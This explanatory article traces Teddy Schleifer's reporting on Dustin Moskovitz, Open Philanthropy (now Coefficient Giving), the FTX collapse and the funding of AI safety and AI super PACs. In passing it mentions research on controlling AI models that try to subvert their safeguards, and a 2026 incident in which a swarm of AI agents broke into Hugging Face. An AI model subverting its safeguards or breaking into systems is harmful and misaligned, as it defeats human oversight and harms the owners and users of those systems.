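# Teddy Schleifer's reporting on Open Philanthropy, Dustin Moskovitz and the funding of AI safety

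## Who Schleifer is and whose money he follows

Theodore "Teddy" Schleifer is an American journalist who covers how very rich people use their money, especially their political donations and philanthropy. He has worked for The New York Times since June 2024, and before that worked for CNN, the technology site Recode and the subscription news company Puck. The donors he has covered include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Moskovitz's wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. Their fortune funds a large share of the charitable work on AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it.

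Much of this money has reached the field through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find how money and careers can do the most good. Its followers try to give equal weight to everyone's interests, wherever they live, which has led them to causes as varied as malaria, factory farming, pandemics, and the possibility that people will build AI systems they can't control. The movement is distinct from AI safety, since many AI safety researchers have no tie to it and many effective altruists give only to global health. But its donors funded AI safety when few others would, so a reporter who follows those donors also follows a good part of the field's budget.

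### From campaign finance to billionaires

Schleifer covered elections before he covered philanthropy. After graduating from Princeton in 2014, he interned for a summer in the Times's Washington bureau, then moved to the Houston Chronicle, where he broke the news that Senator Ted Cruz would run for president. He covered Cruz's campaign and its big donors for CNN, and later led CNN Digital's coverage of money in politics. Most of this account comes from a staff memo by David Halbfinger, the Times's political editor, reprinted in *NY Times hires Schleifer to cover politics and money* (Roush, 2024). In a summer 2021 interview with Michael E. Hartmann for the site Philanthropy Daily, Schleifer said he noticed while at CNN that Washington had reporters covering political money, but hardly anyone was looking closely at what Silicon Valley's rich gave away.

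Vox Media's Recode hired Schleifer after the 2016 election and based him in San Francisco. The editors wrote in their announcement, reprinted by Talking Biz News, that he would "aggressively follow the money in Silicon Valley", by which they seem to have meant investments, start-ups and power struggles inside companies. He gradually moved to covering who manages a fortune once it is made, how its owner thinks about taxes, and what the owner feels obliged to do with it. In 2021 he left to help found Puck, where he wrote under the title The Stratosphere. Puck depends on subscriptions, and most of what he published there is behind a paywall.

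Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, was a very large donor to effective altruist causes and to politicians. Schleifer had been writing about him well before FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to Halbfinger's memo, Schleifer became, "somewhat accidentally", the leading expert on Bankman-Fried's politics and philanthropy, then spent about a year trying to publish something new on the subject every week. He returned to The Times on 3 June 2024 to lead its campaign-finance coverage up to that November's election, and was also expected to work with the business and technology desks.

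### Facts first, by his own account

Schleifer defends the beat as one half of reporting on inequality, arguing that newspapers assign people to cover poverty and should also cover wealth. In *Billionaires, DAFs, and the Changing Face of Philanthropy* (2021), an episode of the podcast The Ethical Rainmaker, he argued that without shared facts about how the richest people spend, everyone argues from press releases, suspicion and what they already believed. He insists that this doesn't commit him to a view of the rich. He told Hartmann that he uses "billionaire" as a plain description, like saying that he has hazel eyes, though he sees people on the left and the right using it as an insult.

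He has also criticized his own coverage. In The Almanac's *Meet the man hunting down how Silicon Valley's billionaires are spending* (2022), he said it probably overstates the power of billionaires and understates that of the much larger class of people who are merely rich. A couple of months earlier, on the Newcomer podcast episode *Keeping Tabs on the Oligarchs (w/Teddy Schleifer)* (2022), he gave an example of the limits of billionaires' power: Michael Bloomberg spent a billion dollars running for president and won a few delegates in American Samoa. He made an exception for philanthropy in small fields, saying that people may live or die depending on which disease a single donor chooses to fund. He was talking about medical research, but AI safety fits the description at least as well, since for most of its history it has been a small field with very few large donors.

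### The forum post

Schleifer's most direct statement of his attitude towards effective altruism is a post introducing himself on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The post, now titled *A new media outlet focused in part on philanthropy*, probably dates from 2022, judging by the replies. In it he called himself a longtime reader and "EA-sympathetic", and said he was trying to report on a question at the heart of the forum, how people with resources can do the most good. He added that he mainly wanted to inform the public about a sector less open than many would like. He listed his stories on Bankman-Fried's pandemic work and on the political activities of Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna fund, and said he was particularly interested in the "collision between EA and Democratic politics".

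It was also a sales pitch. Readers could get one article free in exchange for an email address, and he offered to send any other story to people who asked. So he was looking for subscribers, and quite possibly sources, among the people he covered. That is a reason to read his sympathy with some care, though there was nothing improper in the offer.

Several of the forum's readers questioned how closely the post associated Schleifer with effective altruism. The first to reply pointed out that Schleifer described his job at Puck as "covering power, influence, and ego in Silicon Valley", which sounded less aligned with effective altruism than the post did. The same reader quoted an interview in which Schleifer said he approached the beat not as "a critic or defender of the system", and added that his interview with Bankman-Fried had been fair, and neutral to positive in tone. Schleifer agreed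 with the correction, writing that he was sympathetic but that his primary "ideology" was "pro-transparency above all else".

Another commenter warned more bluntly that "anything you write to Teddy could end up in an article." They advised others to read some of his pieces before engaging with him, and worried that the post "makes him sound more EA than he is". One of the warmer commenters thought the movement got too much silly criticism and would gain from an outsider who took it seriously but still questioned its big players. Somebody else objected that the original title presented Puck as an outlet about philanthropy, when it plainly also covered Hollywood, Wall Street and Washington. Schleifer conceded the point and added the words "in part".

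The warning was good advice about any reporter. The opposite worry, that he was too friendly to these donors, is harder to judge. Newcomer's notes for the March 2022 episode, released eight months before FTX failed, describe Bankman-Fried as one of Schleifer's favourite donors. On the recording, Schleifer sounds more fascinated than admiring. Bankman-Fried interested him as a new type of donor, one who was obsessed with the game and did the data analysis that others left to staff. He named Moskovitz as another example. This is weak evidence that he was too friendly, and his year of weekly digging after FTX collapsed is evidence against it.

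### Why the beat is hard

Schleifer's complaint about his subjects is mostly that they aren't used to being questioned about their philanthropy. Founders and investors expect reporters to dig into their companies, but they are startled by questions about how their foundation is structured or who runs it. He told Newcomer's hosts that publicists in philanthropy had been upset with him merely for calling former employees. In the interview quoted on the forum, he imagined a donor who would accept attacks on their business record but say "don't critique what I'm doing for the kids." He described to Hartmann a kind of doublespeak in which wealthy people say they welcome scrutiny but turn out to want their own version of it.

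The people around the donors are no easier to report on. "In philanthropy, everyone has a conflict of interest," Schleifer said on a podcast that the software company Fluxx put out in October 2021, *Is journalism changing thanks to new billionaires and mega-donations?* He said that what grantees and funders tell each other differs from what gets written down. A charity that depends on one foundation's grants has good reason not to criticise that foundation by name, and a foundation employee who does so could lose their job. Reporting that goes beyond press releases will therefore rely on anonymous sources, and readers can't check what those sources stand to gain. One of Newcomer's hosts raised this problem with him. Schleifer had said that MacKenzie Scott's very fast giving, with almost no staff, might yet end badly, and the host wondered whether he was hearing this from philanthropy professionals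 who would hate to learn that they weren't needed.

Donors can also legally keep their giving out of public view. Some give through private companies or family offices. Others use a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity that the donor pays into now and that may distribute the money to other charities later, or never. According to The Ethical Rainmaker's notes, such funds in the United States held over $140 billion in 2021. The worst case in the notes is Larry Page, the Google co-founder, whose foundation met its minimum yearly payout by moving the money into a donor-advised fund.

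American law sets different disclosure rules for the three main channels for the money. A private foundation has to list its grants in a public annual tax return. A super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates, has to disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may do political work, does not have to disclose them.

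In practice people combine them. A donor gives to a 501(c)(4), which gives to a super PAC, which truthfully reports the nonprofit's name. "Dark money" usually means political spending like this, whose original donor stays hidden. In Carnegie Council's *Is Elon Musk the Future of U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2022), a podcast transcript from just before that year's midterms, Schleifer said that super PACs in both parties were getting more and more of their money this way. He added that the nonprofits were taking money from tax-deductible charities, which don't disclose their donors either. He concluded that reading the public filings had become close to meaningless. That goes too far for foundation grants, where the filings still show who received what, though not who made the decision or why.

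### Moskovitz, Tuna and the grantmaker

Moskovitz was born in 1984, helped start Facebook at Harvard and left in 2008 to co-found Asana, which makes work management software. In 2011 Forbes considered him the world's youngest self-made billionaire because of his stake of just over two per cent in Facebook. That year he and Tuna set up a foundation, Good Ventures, and they have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth during their lifetimes. The Ethical Rainmaker reports that by the spring of 2021 Schleifer was calling Moskovitz "probably the most prominent billionaire philanthropist in effective altruism".

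Good Ventures holds money, and Open Philanthropy advised on how to spend it. The arrangement began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, an organisation that looks for charities with strong evidence behind them. The project became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). GiveWell sold the project's assets to a new company, the Open Philanthropy Project LLC, and transferred the staff with them.

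Open Philanthropy's staff chose the causes, investigated possible grantees and recommended grants. They picked causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little money others already give to it, and what additional money could achieve. For a cause like lead poisoning, they could measure results in people's blood. Coefficient Giving (2025) concedes that formal calculation helps much less when the aim is to make a rare catastrophe less likely, and that the staff then rely on judgement. This surely applies to AI safety.

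Good Ventures can turn down grants that the grantmaker's staff recommend. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published in October 2025 under Coefficient Giving's old name, Open Philanthropy, the staff wrote that they sometimes find excellent opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue. Their example was conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. The grantmaker is not fully independent of its funders either, because Moskovitz and Tuna sit on its board, and Tuna chairs it. A sentence such as "Open Philanthropy funded this think tank" therefore usually means that the staff recommended a grant and that Moskovitz and Tuna, who are married, agreed to it. Outsiders can seldom tell how much each decision counted.

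The AI grants go back to 2015. They have paid for tests of whether AI models can help with hacking, research at Redwood Research on controlling models that try to subvert their safeguards, programmes that train people to enter the field, and work on AI hardware and security at think tanks such as RAND. Critics have attacked some of the Washington grants as an attempt to buy influence. The October essay acknowledged that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It also said that climate philanthropy received $9–15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024, which implies a total for AI safety of between $450 million and $750 million. The essay was an appeal to new donors, which was a reason to make the field look poor, but even $750 million is a small sum for a field that depends so heavily on one couple.

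The wish for other donors also explains why Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It said that it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away over $4 billion, and that it had never merged with Good Ventures because it had always meant to advise other people too. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024, and had supplied more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. Coefficient Giving turned its programmes into funds that outsiders could join, and invited anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. In a Q&A for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of staff answered "Nope" to the question of whether its relationship with the movement would change.

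## What he reported about the movement's funders after FTX

In March 2021, about twenty months before FTX failed, Recode published Schleifer's interview with Bankman-Fried, *How a crypto billionaire decided to become one of Biden's biggest donors*, and described him as a man "who uses math for … everything". Bankman-Fried had made his first political donation less than two months before the 2020 election, giving $350,000 to a group called Vote Tripling PAC, according to Jewish Insider's *The young crypto billionaire who wants to change political fundraising* (2021). Schleifer's later article in Puck, *The notorious S.B.F.* (2022), presented him as the epitome of a new generation of mega-donors.

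In *SBF in Shambles (w/Teddy Schleifer)*, a November 2022 podcast episode from Newcomer, one of the hosts argued that the media had a blind spot for Bankman-Fried because of his effective altruism, his pedigree and his Democratic politics. The host didn't think the bias was corrupt or even conscious, and pointed out that FTX's own investors hadn't seemed to know anything was wrong. The criticism fits Schleifer's early coverage to some extent. Nobody could expect a philanthropy reporter to audit an overseas crypto exchange, but Schleifer's portrayal of a billionaire who does the maths on everything was close to the image Bankman-Fried promoted.

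### The face of the movement

Schleifer assesses the damage mainly in *The Bankman-Fried Mystique*, a conversation with the editor Jon Kelly in Puck. It dates from the second half of November 2022, since they discuss the interview Bankman-Fried gave Vox in the middle of that month and Schleifer still wonders whether there will be criminal charges.

He told Kelly that the collapse had created "an existential crisis for effective altruism", and that the lost money was only part of the reason. A decade earlier the movement had been something like a debating society, whose members read about randomised trials and tried to direct money towards malaria nets. By 2022 they liked to say that they had few funding constraints. Bankman-Fried had become the movement's brand, giving many interviews about "earning to give", which means taking highly paid work in order to donate the proceeds. Schleifer said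 that when Bankman-Fried turned out to be a possible fraudster, the movement's reputation fell with his, whether or not that was fair to everyone else in it.

Bankman-Fried made this worse in his Vox interview by describing talk of ethics as a "dumb game we woke westerners play". Schleifer thought the interview had permanently ended Bankman-Fried's mystique among the true believers, though he wasn't ready to call the donations and the hair an elaborate con.

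He also predicted that no one would ever look at effective altruism in the same way again. That was about right for the name. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, conceded in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the label "has a lot of baggage at this point". The ideas have done better. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found them rebounding in the tech circles that are about to become very rich.

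### Adding up the political money

Kelly asked about Schleifer's estimate that Bankman-Fried had put around $100 million into politics. Schleifer said the figure was "up to" $100 million over three years, based on "some reporting and informed speculation", and then listed what it included.

| Part of the estimate | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions in 2022 | about $40 million | Public disclosures |
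| Gifts from him and his hedge fund to a Democratic super PAC, 2020 | $10 million | Public disclosures |
| A California ballot initiative | $12 million | Schleifer's reporting |
| Guarding Against Pandemics, 2021 | up to $22 million | Schleifer's reporting for the group's revenue; inference for Bankman-Fried's share |
| Total | at most $84 million | |

Schleifer had learned that Guarding Against Pandemics, a 501(c)(4) run by Bankman-Fried's younger brother Gabe, took in about $22 million in 2021. He said that most of this "probably" came from Bankman-Fried, though the group had other donors. If "most" means just over half, the total is about $73 million. The total reaches Schleifer's "north of $80 million" only if Bankman-Fried gave more than $18 million of the $22 million. Either way, at least $16 million of the $100 million isn't matched to any item. Money the group raised in 2022 could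 fill some of the gap, but Schleifer gave no figure for it. Some money may also be counted twice if any of the ballot spending passed through the group.

The estimate is reasonable as long as it is given as "up to" $100 million. Schleifer wanted other journalists to look at the large sums. He couldn't understand why they were hounding members of Congress over cheques for $2,900, and it would take more than 34,000 of those to make $100 million.

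The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Bankman-Fried, Political Money, and the Crash of FTX* offers a partial check. It counts over $89 million in public contributions since 2019, but these were made by a larger group that included Bankman-Fried, his brother, the staff of FTX and the executives of his hedge fund, Alameda Research. Schleifer reported that one of those colleagues, Ryan Salame, spent $24 million backing Republicans. Subtracting that leaves about $65 million, which still covers several people and excludes dark money.

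The dark money could be large. Bankman-Fried claimed after the collapse that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats, and had hidden the Republican gifts because reporters would "freak" out. If that were true, Schleifer's ceiling would probably be too low. The institute treated his statements as a mix of "poetry and truth", which seems wise. It also noted that plenty of money from Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had gone to Republicans on the public record.

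The criminal case then cast doubt on even the documented parts. Fortune (2023) reported that a judge unsealed an indictment in February 2023 alleging that FTX had used customers' deposits to make tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions to both parties. Prosecutors had already alleged that Bankman-Fried and others made corporate contributions and reported them under another person's name. Schleifer had told Kelly that the $24 million was Salame's own money, but had also reported that some of Bankman-Fried's political advisers guided Salame's giving. If Bankman-Fried was directing those gifts, the itemised total rises to as much as $108 million.

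### Second-biggest donor to whom?

Schleifer also said flatly that Bankman-Fried had not been the second-biggest donor to Biden in 2020, correcting a claim that was spreading through right-wing media.

Friendlier outlets had helped to start the claim that Bankman-Fried was Biden's second-largest donor. Fortune (2021) called him Biden's second-largest "CEO donor", after Michael Bloomberg, because of a $5.2 million gift to a super PAC supporting Biden. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to effective altruists, introduced him on its podcast as the second-largest public donor to Biden's campaign. That description left out "CEO", so it ranked him among all public donors rather than only chief executives. Schleifer's own Recode headline had described him as one of Biden's biggest donors, which is vaguer and easier to defend.

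Bankman-Fried was the Democrats' second-biggest individual donor in the 2021–22 cycle, according to OpenSecrets figures in Fortune (2022), and Reason put only George Soros ahead of him. Schleifer argued that this ranking exaggerated his importance in the party. Of the roughly $40 million he gave, $27 million went to his own super PAC for use in Democratic primaries, and half of that backed a single longshot candidate in Oregon, Carrick Flynn. Schleifer had heard many stories of Democrats trying to get Bankman-Fried's money and few of anyone succeeding. Schleifer said the party's obsession was with what Bankman-Fried might give in a few years.

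The Institute for New Economic Thinking instead interpreted the same donations as a campaign to keep crypto lightly regulated. It found gifts to at least 19 members of the House Agriculture Committee, which helps oversee the regulator that FTX preferred. Schleifer said little to Kelly about this motive, and it deserved more attention. The gifts were far smaller than the sums spent on the primaries, but a member of Congress may notice even a modest cheque from a company with business before their committee.

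He was more careful about Mind the Gap, a network co-founded by Bankman-Fried's mother, Barbara Fried, that advises wealthy Democratic donors. Schleifer had revealed its existence at Recode in 2020, and now conservatives were building conspiracy theories around it. He told Kelly that Bankman-Fried was one of its 2,200 donors, but that he didn't know how much of its money Bankman-Fried had given. Bankman-Fried had once told Schleifer that he had "consulted" for the network, while the network said he never had an official role. Schleifer gave both versions and said his own guess was that Bankman-Fried had given his mother some informal advice.

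### The orphaned projects

The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, had opened in February 2022. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* puts its donations at over $190 million, while Schleifer said that it claimed to have committed over $160 million. It funded work such as AI safety and pandemic preparedness under the banner of longtermism, the view that people today owe a great deal to future generations. Observers had expected it to supply as much as 40 per cent of the movement's longtermist grants that year.

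Bankman-Fried's giving had no endowment behind it. He had told The New York Times in October 2022 that it was "pay-as-we-go" because too little of his wealth was in cash. The grants therefore stopped almost at once when FTX failed. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees and said they could answer questions only in a personal capacity.

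Schleifer returned to the Effective Altruism Forum that month to announce a Puck story about what would happen to Bankman-Fried's political, philanthropic and media projects, and offered anonymity to anyone who wanted to talk. One reader reminded the others that the movement had official advice on dealing with journalists, and another called the story "pretty balanced and accurate". The collapse also hurt journalism. On 11 November Schleifer had listed news organisations with grants from Bankman-Fried, including ProPublica, The Intercept, Semafor and Vox, whose parent company had employed Schleifer at Recode.

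He told Kelly that he had reported talks about Moskovitz rescuing some of the projects that had lost their funding. This has some support. In a statement carried by Fortune (2022), ProPublica said that the Bankman-Fried family's foundation, Building a Stronger Future, was talking to other funders about taking over part of its grants. ProPublica didn't name Moskovitz, however, and no wholesale rescue followed. In December, ProPublica (2022) said it would return the $1.6 million it had received of a $5 million grant, and ended the relationship.

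Open Philanthropy instead let the affected grantees apply like anyone else. Its call for applications, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, covered people who had never received the money the Future Fund promised them, and people who had received it but wanted to give it back to FTX's creditors. The staff promised to take the disruption into account but warned that they might reject a sizeable fraction of applications. They also didn't expect to insure grantees against clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's administrators sue to recover money it paid out earlier. Five months later a reader asked how many grants had resulted, and nobody answered in the thread.

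### Back to one couple

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it was poorer too. Moskovitz's fortune, excluding money already in foundations, had fallen from $21 billion to $12 billion in a year, according to Inside Philanthropy, largely because Meta's shares had fallen. On 10 November, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, paused most new longtermist commitments and said that the staff would have to "raise the bar". The bar is a rough standard for how much good a project must be expected to do per dollar. With the Future Fund's grantees now seeking the same money, Open Philanthropy could fund a smaller share of applicants, and some projects it would have backed in October no longer met the standard. Some effective altruists argued that it should instead spend faster, because the researchers and their ideas were all still there and each remaining dollar should therefore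 do more good.

The pause ended in January 2023. By then the movement, which had briefly had two very large funders for its longtermist work, was back to one. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of causes and, by default, to enter no new ones in the near term. Research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, was one area that lost support, and people in the field understood that wild animal welfare was another. The exits came to less than 5 per cent of Good Ventures' yearly grants, but they mattered to people working on such questions because hardly anyone else funded that work.

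Moskovitz told critics that his energy was limited as well as his money. Every cause took some of it, and he found it harder to spend on causes where he lacked conviction, such as insect welfare. He had also seen FTX's arrival as the beginning of a movement with many funders, and when FTX disappeared he again became preoccupied with the lack of other funders. Open Philanthropy itself described such heavy reliance on one funder as a structural risk. In October 2025 its staff reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, which was good news for that field but also showed how much still depended on the couple's views.

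### The money from the AI companies

Coefficient Giving has grown quickly since then. Berger wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it had directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than half. Spending on technical AI safety research rose from $46 million to $157 million. By September 2026 it was on track to give away $2 billion that year, according to Smith, and by November its total since 2014 had passed $8 billion, according to Pollard.

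New donors have so far joined Moskovitz and Tuna but have not come close to replacing them. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about a fifth of the 2025 money, up from perhaps 15 per cent the year before, but the couple's contribution also rose, from roughly $550 million to $800 million. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced one of the largest recent pledges, from Coefficient Giving, and GiveWell has attributed the renewed support partly to growth in Good Ventures' assets.

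A much larger sum may be coming. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offer price. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company will put a further 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and that about half its employees take part in a donation-matching scheme. For some early hires, the match was three to one. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds a 26 per cent stake in the company, worth about $130 billion.

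Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety. Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how big Coefficient Giving would become, because its prospective Anthropic donors were just a bunch of individuals, and that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The company's own fund looks like a poor substitute for Moskovitz and Tuna's AI safety funding, because Anthropic says that much of its safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, perhaps including help for workers whom AI displaces. The OpenAI Foundation seems more likely to help, since one of its main areas is "AI resilience", where Berger sees considerable overlap with Coefficient Giving's grants.

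For independent researchers, the source of the money matters as well as the amount. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, and Berger said that such outside expertise "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. If their shares fell sharply, many of the new donors would lose money at the same time, much as the Future Fund's backers did. The old donors wouldn't be fully protected either. An extract from The New York Times posted by Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reports that Moskovitz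 was an early investor in Anthropic, although he and his wife have since moved their stake into a nonprofit.

The comparison with FTX is imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI sell products to very large numbers of customers, and thousands of employees making their own choices are less likely than a single couple to abandon a cause all at once. Having many independent donors should help smaller causes most. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he expects mid-sized donors to matter a great deal.

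## Election money, from Moskovitz's gifts to the AI super PACs

Moskovitz has been giving to political campaigns since 2016, longer than the roughly three years Bankman-Fried spent as a donor. He began reluctantly. Before September 2016 he had made one federal campaign contribution, of $5,200, to the husband of another Facebook co-founder, according to PBS. He then published an essay on Medium, "Compelled to Act", in which he promised $20 million to help elect Hillary Clinton and other Democrats and defeat Donald Trump, whom he called dangerous and divisive.

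Moskovitz also wrote in the essay that he and Tuna had "reservations about anyone using large amounts of money to influence elections", but that doing as much good as they could meant using the tools available to them. This applied ordinary effective altruist reasoning to a presidential race. Fortune (2016), citing CNN, reported that the pledge would make him the third-biggest donor of that election. In October he announced another $15 million, some of it for the pro-Clinton super PAC Priorities USA (Salon, 2016). That brought his pledges to $35 million. Clinton lost, and Schleifer later wrote that Moskovitz regretted getting involved too late.

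### Late on purpose

In 2020 Moskovitz deliberately waited until the last weeks of the campaign to give heavily to Future Forward, a little-known Democratic super PAC. Schleifer reported in Recode on 20 October that the group was about to flood television with advertisements against Trump. Donors had given it $66 million between the start of September and the middle of October, according to *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz*, Fox Business' account of the story. At least $22 million of that came from Moskovitz, who had already given $1 million in July.

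Future Forward had tested advertisements all year before buying more than $100 million of airtime between late September and election day. Moskovitz had studied how to affect voters and thought a strong message just before people vote works best. Schleifer called the gift Moskovitz's "single biggest public bet yet" on that evidence, in a passage quoted by Political Wire.

Schleifer had also obtained a memo to donors about the Senate race in Texas. It put the chance of a Democratic win at 23 per cent and estimated that two weeks of heavy advertising could raise it to between 35 and 55 per cent. Future Forward then spent almost $11 million on the race, and the Democrat lost. One defeat can't refute such a forecast, but the width of the range suggests that the forecast was less exact than the memo's style implied.

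The final sum was much larger than was known in October. *Future Forward USA PAC (FF PAC)*, a profile by FactCheck.org, puts Moskovitz's total for the 2020 election at almost $46 million, which made him the group's largest individual donor. Schleifer was right to write "at least", because about half the money either arrived after the period he covered or was missing from his figures.

Moskovitz may have given more than $46 million. Future Forward raised $151.4 million, of which about $61 million came from its own 501(c)(4) and over $7 million from another dark-money nonprofit, the Sixteen Thirty Fund. The public therefore can't tell who originally gave about 45 per cent of the super PAC's money.

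### "DustinBucks"

*DustinBucks* (Schleifer, 2024), published in Puck on 20 March, is Schleifer's closest study of Moskovitz as a political donor. It opens in February at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco, where President Biden meets Moskovitz, then 39, for the first time. Schleifer judged that Moskovitz had probably done more than any other donor to put Biden in the White House.

That detail supports Schleifer's portrait of Moskovitz, since a donor on that scale who wanted to meet the president could surely have arranged it sooner. Schleifer found him unlike any other very rich donor he had covered, "insanely intelligent" and well read on politics, but "skeptical, almost hostile, toward the influence-peddling game". Schleifer also saw some fault in this reluctance. He wrote that Moskovitz had sometimes seemed to shirk the civic duty he praised, by shying away from using his money to get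 what he wanted politically. The article's standfirst said he was "finally leaning into his power", with the aim of beating back "the Andreessens and Musks of the world".

The meeting's "ostensible predicate", which nobody had reported before, was to discuss AI safety. Schleifer wrote that the subject had consumed Moskovitz for the past year or two. But he thought the "subtext was obvious": the president's side hoped Moskovitz and Tuna would spend as much as they had in 2020. Shortly afterwards the couple gave at least one "super-max" cheque of $929,000. That is more than a candidate's own campaign can legally take from one person, so a gift of this size goes to a joint fund that the campaign shares with party committees.

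These claims don't all have the same support. Moskovitz confirmed the meeting on the record, saying that he and Tuna "were excited to meet President Biden and thank him for his work". Schleifer used "I'm told" when reporting the cheque, which means an unnamed person told him about it. The subtext is his own interpretation, but it's plausible, since when a president seeking re-election meets a billionaire, somebody on his staff is usually thinking about money.

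The article's weakest number is the one for 2020. Schleifer wrote that Moskovitz spent more than $50 million to elect Biden, and that the real figure, with dark money, was "probably more like twice that", again adding "I'm told". The standfirst gave the figure as "up to $100 million", which presents Schleifer's likely total as a maximum. Another $50 million from Moskovitz could have passed through Future Forward's nonprofit, but it would have made up around four-fifths of what the nonprofit sent to the super PAC. He could also have used other groups. Public records can't settle the total, and neither can later counts, such as Fortune's (2024) of more than $55 million to Democrats over four years, because they can't include undisclosed gifts.

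The meeting is weak evidence that Moskovitz bought AI policy. Schleifer established that Moskovitz got access and that a large gift followed. The article's opening account of the meeting contains no request from Moskovitz, no promise from Biden and no decision that changed afterwards. Biden had signed his main executive order on AI in October 2023, almost four months before the meeting. Schleifer's own reading also fits poorly with bribery, because in his reading Biden's side was asking for something, and AI safety was the topic that would bring a reluctant donor into the room. Moskovitz also began giving money to defeat Trump years before he became preoccupied with AI safety.

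A critic could still fairly object to the meeting. Many researchers would have liked to explain AI risk to the president, and Moskovitz got the chance largely because he was rich. Whatever he said had little time to have an effect, because Biden left the race that July and Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office.

### Two networks

Moskovitz gave his election money to Democrats, mainly to beat Trump. The AI super PACs that Schleifer covered at The New York Times instead back candidates of both parties, based only on the candidates' views on AI.

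The first large AI super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a crypto super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a very large fund, spending it against candidates who want regulation, and rewarding friendly candidates in both parties.

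In late 2025 the Times reported on a planned rival network, whose organisers hoped to raise about $50 million and eventually match Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the network. According to Gizmodo, Carson had been talking to rich donors across the industry, including people at Anthropic and OpenAI. The organisers had allegedly joked about calling themselves "z16a", a play on Andreessen Horowitz's nickname, "a16z".

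They settled on Public First. Its top organization is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that works with three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. In February 2026 Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), the company complained that "vast resources" had gone to political groups opposed to AI safeguards. Futurism, citing the Times, wrongly described the gift as money for a new super PAC. The mistake matters because the money went to the nonprofit and Anthropic had ruled out spending it on federal elections. Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July and barred its use in state and local elections too, according to NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*.

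The restriction probably matters less than it sounds, because Public First Action can spend Anthropic's money on staff, polling and public education, which frees more of its other donors' money for elections.

Schleifer's main article on the contest appeared around 30 May. He called the contest "effectively a proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*. By then the two groups had spent nearly $24 million and promised over $100 million more. An aggregator's summary, *Rival AI Super PACs Clash in Midterm Election Spending War*, quotes him on "canceled ad purchases, bruised egos and fearful candidates". One group refused to work with the other even in a race where both nominally supported the same candidate.

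OpenAI objected that it had "not made donations to any super PACs" and that anyone at the company who dealt with Leading the Future did so in a personal capacity. Pixel Envy replied that this is technically true but means little when OpenAI's president is funding the group and OpenAI's head of global affairs encouraged its founding. That seems right, but the sides are less clearly divided than "proxy war" suggests. According to a CNBC report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Carson has said that employees of OpenAI and Google gave to Public First Action too, so some OpenAI staff were funding opposition to their president's super PAC.

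### Who paid for Public First?

Public First relies on the kind of dark money that Schleifer complained about in 2022. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, published in April 2026, Public First Action had by then sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. All of that money must have come from anonymous donors, because Anthropic was the group's only publicly known donor and Anthropic's money couldn't go to elections.

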